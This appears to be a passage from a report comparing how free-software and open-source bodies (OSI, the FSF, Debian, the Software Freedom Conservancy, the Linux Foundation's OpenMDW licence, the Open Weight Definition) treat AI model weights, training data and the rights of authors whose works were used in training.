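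Whether a model passes the Open Source Initiative's assessment depends little on how its developer treated authors. Pythia passed, although EleutherAI trained it on the Pile, a collection that included Books3. StarCoder2 would have needed different terms to pass, even though its developers followed Software Heritage's principles, which ask for a way to let programmers exclude their code. A model released only for research would also fail, even if its developer had paid every author.

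OSI set out to protect people who receive a model, and it says plainly that its definition doesn't enforce ethical development. If a model meets the definition, a start-up can use, study, change and share it without asking the developer, but novelists whose work was used to train it may still have a claim.

Authors had a place in the process, at least in theory. One of the six stakeholder groups OSI identified was people affected by AI without choosing to use it, and OSI gave content creators as an example. But the two organisations it listed as endorsing the definition from that group, the Digital Public Goods Alliance and OpenForum Europe, do not represent authors.

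The data information could still help authors more than an MIT licence does. A developer that fully met the requirement would have to identify the books it trained on that are publicly available or on sale, which is more than the AI Act's summary requires. A novelist could find out that her book was in the training data without extracting passages from the weights, though she would still need a law or a court to do anything about it.

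## How free-software groups and other bodies have treated weights

Many people in the free software movement think OSI asked too little of developers, because users can't fully study or change a model without its training data. The Free Software Foundation (FSF) holds this view, and Debian's volunteers nearly voted on it. The Linux Foundation and a smaller group, the Open Source Alliance, don't require the data. The Linux Foundation's licence covers whatever parts of a model a developer chooses to release, and the Alliance wrote a definition for weights released without their training data.

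### The Free Software Foundation's unfinished criteria

The Free Software Foundation has been working on criteria for "free machine learning applications" since 2024 and has settled the main point. In a statement quoted by FOSS Force, it says it won't call such an application free unless all its training data and the related scripts are free too. It took the same view when it asked Anthropic for complete training inputs.

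FSF staff explained their thinking in February 2025 at FOSDEM, a free software conference in Brussels. According to the slides published by FOSDEM, they agreed with OSI that training data and weights have no real equivalent of source code, but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that users should get everything they need to control what the model does for them, including the means to adjust it and to retrain it from scratch. They also wrote that the FSF "should not lower standards" and should be aspirational.

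Few users could afford to retrain a large model, so this freedom may have little practical use. A post on OSI's forum, *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, gives a better reason for wanting the data. Much of the work on a model goes into collecting and curating its dataset, and outsiders who can't see the dataset can't help improve it. They can adjust the finished weights, but they still depend on whoever controls the next version.

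The FSF makes no exception for data that a developer can't lawfully share. If a company buys a million novels and trains on them, it can't give users the right to copy and alter those novels, so the FSF wouldn't call the resulting application free. In 2024 the foundation discussed medical records, which a developer may have good moral reasons to withhold. It would still call an application trained on them non-free, but thought using it could be excusable for work as important as diagnosing disease. OSI used much the same example to justify letting developers withhold data and still call their AI open source.

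The FSF seems more honest about what users are missing. Its answer also does less to excuse a developer that withholds novels, since a chatbot that drafts emails is hardly vital to society. But the foundation hasn't worked out how far the excuse extends, and its slides list the morality of using machine learning applications as an open question.

In the transcript of FOSDEM's *FSF's criteria for free machine learning applications* (2025), the speakers called the criteria a work in progress, said they weren't machine learning experts, and asked for feedback. The FSF has published no final criteria. The Free Software Directory, its catalogue of free programs, assesses only the software in a machine learning application, according to the directory's *Machine Learning Team* page, which warns that the data and the model may also affect users' freedom. A free program for running models can therefore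 appear in the catalogue even if most people use it to run Llama.

### Debian's debate

Debian distributes software, so it has to make a practical decision that the FSF can put off. The "main" section of its archive is the operating system itself and contains only software that meets the Debian Free Software Guidelines. Free programs that depend on something non-free go into "contrib", and software that fails the guidelines can go into "non-free" if Debian may lawfully distribute it.

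In April 2025 Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, proposed a general resolution, which is a vote of all Debian's developers. Under the proposal (*General Resolution*, 2025), a model released under a free licence but without its original training data or training program would not have met the guidelines, so it could not have entered main. Zhou left open whether it could go into non-free.

The proposal calls the release of a useful model under MIT or Apache 2.0 "a generous act" and a great contribution to society, but Zhou argued that such a release can still fall short of software freedom. This is a difficulty for the view that free release makes up for what a developer owes the commons, because Debian is one of the main groups maintaining that commons, and its developers were considering whether to exclude most of these models from the distribution's main section.

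Supporters of the proposal rejected the idea that weights are a model's source. One developer accepted that people can make some changes with the weights alone, but not every change they might want. The developer also pointed out that nobody can learn from the weights how the model's makers labelled the data. He or she admitted that Debian doesn't really know how to store huge datasets, but thought this was a poor excuse for abandoning its policy of providing source.

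Zhou acknowledged a drawback in an appendix published by Debian, predicting that almost no existing model good enough to be useful could enter main. He also saw a paradox in individuals and volunteer communities defining a kind of free software that they can't easily make. In the early days of free software, one person could write a program like the text editor Emacs and declare it free, but training a large model today is much harder for such groups. The Comma models have since improved the outlook slightly, though a well-supported research team trained them, not a hobbyist.

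Nobody knew how much existing software the rule would affect. In a reply on Debian's mailing list, *Re* (2025), a participant asked how many such models were already in main. Debian normally wants an estimate before it adopts a policy that would suddenly make existing packages unfit for release.

Thorsten Glaser, another developer, drafted a rival proposal that would have required each model's package to carry the copyright notices from its training inputs. It would also have kept code out of main if the programmer had written it with help from a non-free model. Glaser was much more hostile to AI than Zhou, but a reader commenting on the Linux news site LWN argued that Zhou's proposal might be stricter. If a free model was trained on non-free data that Debian may redistribute, Glaser's proposal would have allowed the model into contrib and put the data in non-free. One developer read Zhou's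 proposal as barring such a model even from contrib.

Zhou withdrew the proposal before a vote, so Debian has no project-wide ruling on whether a model without its data may enter main.

In August 2026 Debian voted on whether contributors may use language models in their Debian work. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) offered eight options, plus "None of the above". The strictest would have banned contributions made with language models. One of its supporters' complaints was that AI companies scrape the web "without any regard for license, copyright, or even established conventions". The winning option neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools and makes contributors responsible for whatever they submit. Voters preferred it to the ban by 287 to 115.

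The winning text leaves open whether a model's output derives from the works it was trained on, and it does not cover putting models into main. It keeps Debian's existing policies on licensing and software freedom in force. The result shows that most voters would tolerate the use of these tools, but it is weak evidence about what they would let Debian distribute, since a programmer can use a proprietary model at work and still not want one in a free operating system.

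### The Software Freedom Conservancy

The Software Freedom Conservancy began by considering the programmers whose code was used to train the models. Its policy fellow, Bradley Kuhn, wrote an essay about GitHub's Copilot in 2022, and the Conservancy set up a committee of experts later that year. It also held listening sessions with the projects it supports. This work led to what the Conservancy calls an aspirational statement of how AI for programming should work to respect users' software freedom as far as possible.

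Kuhn objected that OSI's definition doesn't let the public reproduce a system. In October 2024 he wrote on the Conservancy's website that OSI had asked too little of developers on the licensing and disclosure of their training sets. A licensing rule would matter to authors as well as users, because it would apply to the works in those sets.

In June 2026, the Software Freedom Conservancy published *LLM Backed Generative AI Recommendations*, which gives practical advice to help free-software contributors who use proprietary models anyway "minimize the damage". It acknowledges that contributors approach these systems from a variety of perspectives. The advice covers writing code with AI, and the Conservancy hasn't published a test for which models count as free.

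It also hasn't conceded that copyright doesn't cover weights. In March 2026 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Thaler v. Perlmutter, leaving in place a ruling that a computer program can't be the sole author of a copyrighted picture. Some programmers feared for copyleft. Kühn (2026), in *SCOTUS Declines to Hear LLM-Backed AI Case Regarding Copyright*, told them not to panic, because the court hadn't considered copyright in a model's weights or in the works used to train it. This is a fair reading of a narrow case, which leaves copyleft authors with an argument they might still win but doesn't settle it in their favor.

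### What OpenMDW grants

The Linux Foundation, which hosts Linux and many other shared software projects, wanted to make models simpler to license. Michael Dolan, a senior vice-president at the foundation, writes in *For Approval* (2026), a request for OSI to approve the OpenMDW licence, that researchers who wanted to publish their models found it complicated to choose one licence for the code, another for the documentation and perhaps a third for the weights. OpenMDW is meant to cover all three.

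OpenMDW lets recipients use, change, share and sell everything in the release, under any copyright, patent, database right or trade secret that the provider can license. The MIT licence doesn't mention patents, database rights or trade secrets, and Apache 2.0 mentions only patents among these. OpenMDW doesn't require developers to release any particular component, so it can cover weights released without data. Anyone who passes the materials on must keep the licence and notices attached. The licence doesn't limit what people do with a model's output.

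Dolan doubts that copyright covers weights at all. He told TechTarget, in *A legal minefield*, that a file of weights is "basically data at that point". Listing several kinds of right means developers don't have to guess which one applies.

Like the MIT licence, OpenMDW comes with no warranty that the materials don't infringe third parties' rights. It makes the recipient "solely responsible" for clearing any copyrights embodied in the materials and for getting whatever consents a use may require. If a developer trains on a novel without permission and the weights retain part of it, a bank or start-up that downloads the model is responsible for clearing the rights. This is awkward because OpenMDW doesn't require the developer to publish its data, so the bank may not know whose permission it needs.

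Pamela Chestek, a lawyer who took part in OSI's public review, worried that a court might read this clause as a duty. The licence grants its rights "subject to your compliance", so a user who failed to clear the rights might lose the licence. Dolan replied that the clause only allocates risk. He argued that it doesn't contain the words "you shall clear", and that reading it as a duty would oblige every user to investigate the training data before running the model, which no known permissive licence does. Chestek asked why the clause was there if the ordinary disclaimer already allocated the risk, and suggested rewording it as a recommendation. Dolan admitted that her criticism of the drafting was "probably fair". His reading is more plausible, but a licence meant to simplify things shouldn't need its author to explain it.

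### Losing the licence by suing

The sharper dispute concerns version 1.1 of the licence, released in May 2026. Under version 1.0, a user lost the licence by suing someone over patents in the model. Version 1.1 extends this to copyright suits, with an exception for people who sue in response to a suit against them.

Users of a model under the OpenMDW licence lose that licence if they go to court claiming that the model infringes their copyright. A programmer who runs her business on such a model would lose her licence by suing, even if the developer had copied her code unlawfully. The clause also covers anyone who "voluntarily" takes part in such a suit, so it may apply to a novelist who joins a case that somebody else started.

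Chestek thinks the clause is antithetical to open source. Copyright infringement requires copying, she argues, so the clause protects a developer that acted deliberately from the person whose work it copied. She says that such a person "cannot bring a claim". Dolan answers that the programmer can still sue, win damages and perhaps stop distribution of the model. In his view, the programmer gives up only the model, which she has just told a court is unlawful. He compares the programmer's position with that of SCO, a company that claimed Linux infringed its rights while it went on distributing Linux itself.

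Dolan is right that nobody loses the right to sue. But SCO makes a poor comparison with a programmer who built her product on a model before she learned what was in it. She would have to choose between her claim and her business, at least until she could switch models, and many people in her position would drop the claim. The clause therefore works in the developer's favour even when the developer is plainly in the wrong. (If Dolan is also right that there is no copyright in weights, she may be able to carry on using them without a licence, unless the terms bind her as a contract.)

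Company licences can be harsher. A message in the same discussion, *For Approval*, notes that Llama's similar clause also covers claims about the model's output. The MIT licence has no such clause, and Apache 2.0's applies only to patents, so a model under either is a better choice for an author who wants to keep the option of suing.

OSI has not announced a decision on the licence. McCoy Smith, quoted in *For Approval* (Fontana, 2026), explained that OSI judges AI licences against both its software definition and its AI definition. Approval would cover only the licence, so a model released under it could still not qualify as open source AI. Developers have not waited for the decision. OpenMDW counted 12 groups of publishers using one version or the other by the end of August, and NVIDIA has adopted version 1.1 for several model families.

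### The Open Weight Definition

The Open Source Alliance wanted a respectable name for models released without their data. Its convenor, Sam Johnston, presented a draft Open Weight Definition in Paris in January 2025 and again at an international AI summit there in February. According to the Alliance's *Open Weight Definition Aims to Prevent Open Source AI “Open Washing”* (2025), companies had been calling models open source while withholding their data. The Alliance hoped they would use the more modest label "open weight" instead.

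The draft has ten criteria, kept as close as possible to those of the Open Source Definition. To qualify, a developer must let anyone download, use and distribute the model, including commercially, without restrictions, fees or prior approval. Users may have only limited ways to study or change it, such as watching how it responds or fine-tuning it.

The Alliance is stricter than OSI about the words "open source". It follows Bruce Perens, who wrote the original software definition and treats training data as a model's source code. OpenWeight's draft *Open Weight Definition (OWD)* therefore reserves "Open Weight" for models whose source data is unavailable or not "appropriately licensed". By that rule, a developer that trained on unlicensed novels couldn't call its model open source, even if it published them all. It could still call the model Open Weight, so the missing permission would affect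 only the label.

The definition is still a draft, version 0.1, and its name is confusing because most people call any model they can download "open-weight". That includes Llama 4, which would fail the Alliance's criteria because Meta can refuse a licence to its largest competitors. The analyst firm RedMonk reports that a G7 paper on AI openness, prepared with input from OSI and others, describes the meanings of both "Open-Weight" and "Open Source AI" as contested.

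### Three releases compared

The table applies four of these tests to three releases. "Inferred" means the body hasn't ruled on that release and the answer follows from its published position. The Conservancy has no pass-or-fail test for models, and OpenMDW is a licence that a developer can attach to almost anything, so neither has a column.

| Release | OSI's AI definition | FSF's position | Debian's main, under the withdrawn 2025 proposal | Open Weight Definition (draft) |
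|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4: MIT weights, no training data | Fails (inferred) | Not free (inferred) | Excluded (inferred) | Qualifies (inferred) |
| OLMo: weights with data and code | Passed a trial review, which OSI doesn't treat as certification | Probably not free (inferred) | Unclear (inferred) | Qualifies (inferred) |
| Llama 4: weights under Meta's own licence | Fails (inferred from OSI's view of earlier Llama licences) | Not free (inferred) | Excluded, because the licence itself breaks Debian's guidelines (inferred) | Fails (inferred) |

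OLMo is the hard case because Ai2 publishes the data, but much of it comes from ordinary web pages whose authors never gave the public permission to copy and alter them. The FSF wants training data to be free, and a blog post isn't free in that sense just because it can be downloaded. Zhou's text required the original data but left open whether the data had to meet Debian's guidelines too. If it did, OLMo would not qualify. The Comma models, trained only on public domain and openly licensed text, would have a much better chance of being accepted by both the FSF and Debian.

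### What users may do and how developers got the works

OpenMDW and the Open Weight Definition set terms for what users may do with a model, but neither requires the training data to come from a lawful source. A developer could download a pirate library, train on it, publish the weights under OpenMDW and meet the Alliance's criteria for Open Weight. OSI would require the same developer to disclose where the books came from, but not to have obtained them lawfully.

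The FSF's position is stricter. Under it, a developer that trains on a novel can't produce a free application if the novelist keeps the usual rights, because she hasn't allowed the public to share and rewrite her book. This holds however generously the developer licenses the weights. Of these bodies' positions, the FSF's is the closest to the authors' view that free release excuses nothing.

The foundation reached this position by thinking about users, though, so its test can give results that the people whose work was used wouldn't want. A developer might pay every novelist for a licence to train, on the usual condition that it doesn't give the books away. Even if the novelists are content, the application isn't free by the FSF's test, because users can't have the data. Another developer might train on code that a programmer released under the GPL, credit her, and publish the code and the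 model on the same terms. That model meets the test's requirements for data even if she hates the idea of AI learning from her work.

A rule that training data must be free mainly protects authors who never offered their work to the public. It would also push developers towards openly licensed text, which many authors' groups want for their own reasons. Free-software groups and authors' groups could therefore support the same rule without agreeing on whom it is meant to protect.

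Some Debian developers objected on authors' behalf. One of the eight options in the 2026 vote listed "exploitation of authors" among the reasons to reject language models as far as practical. Voters preferred "None of the above" to it, by 230 to 176. Glaser's requirement to include copyright notices from the training inputs would have credited authors in every copy of the model that Debian shipped, but it never reached a ballot.
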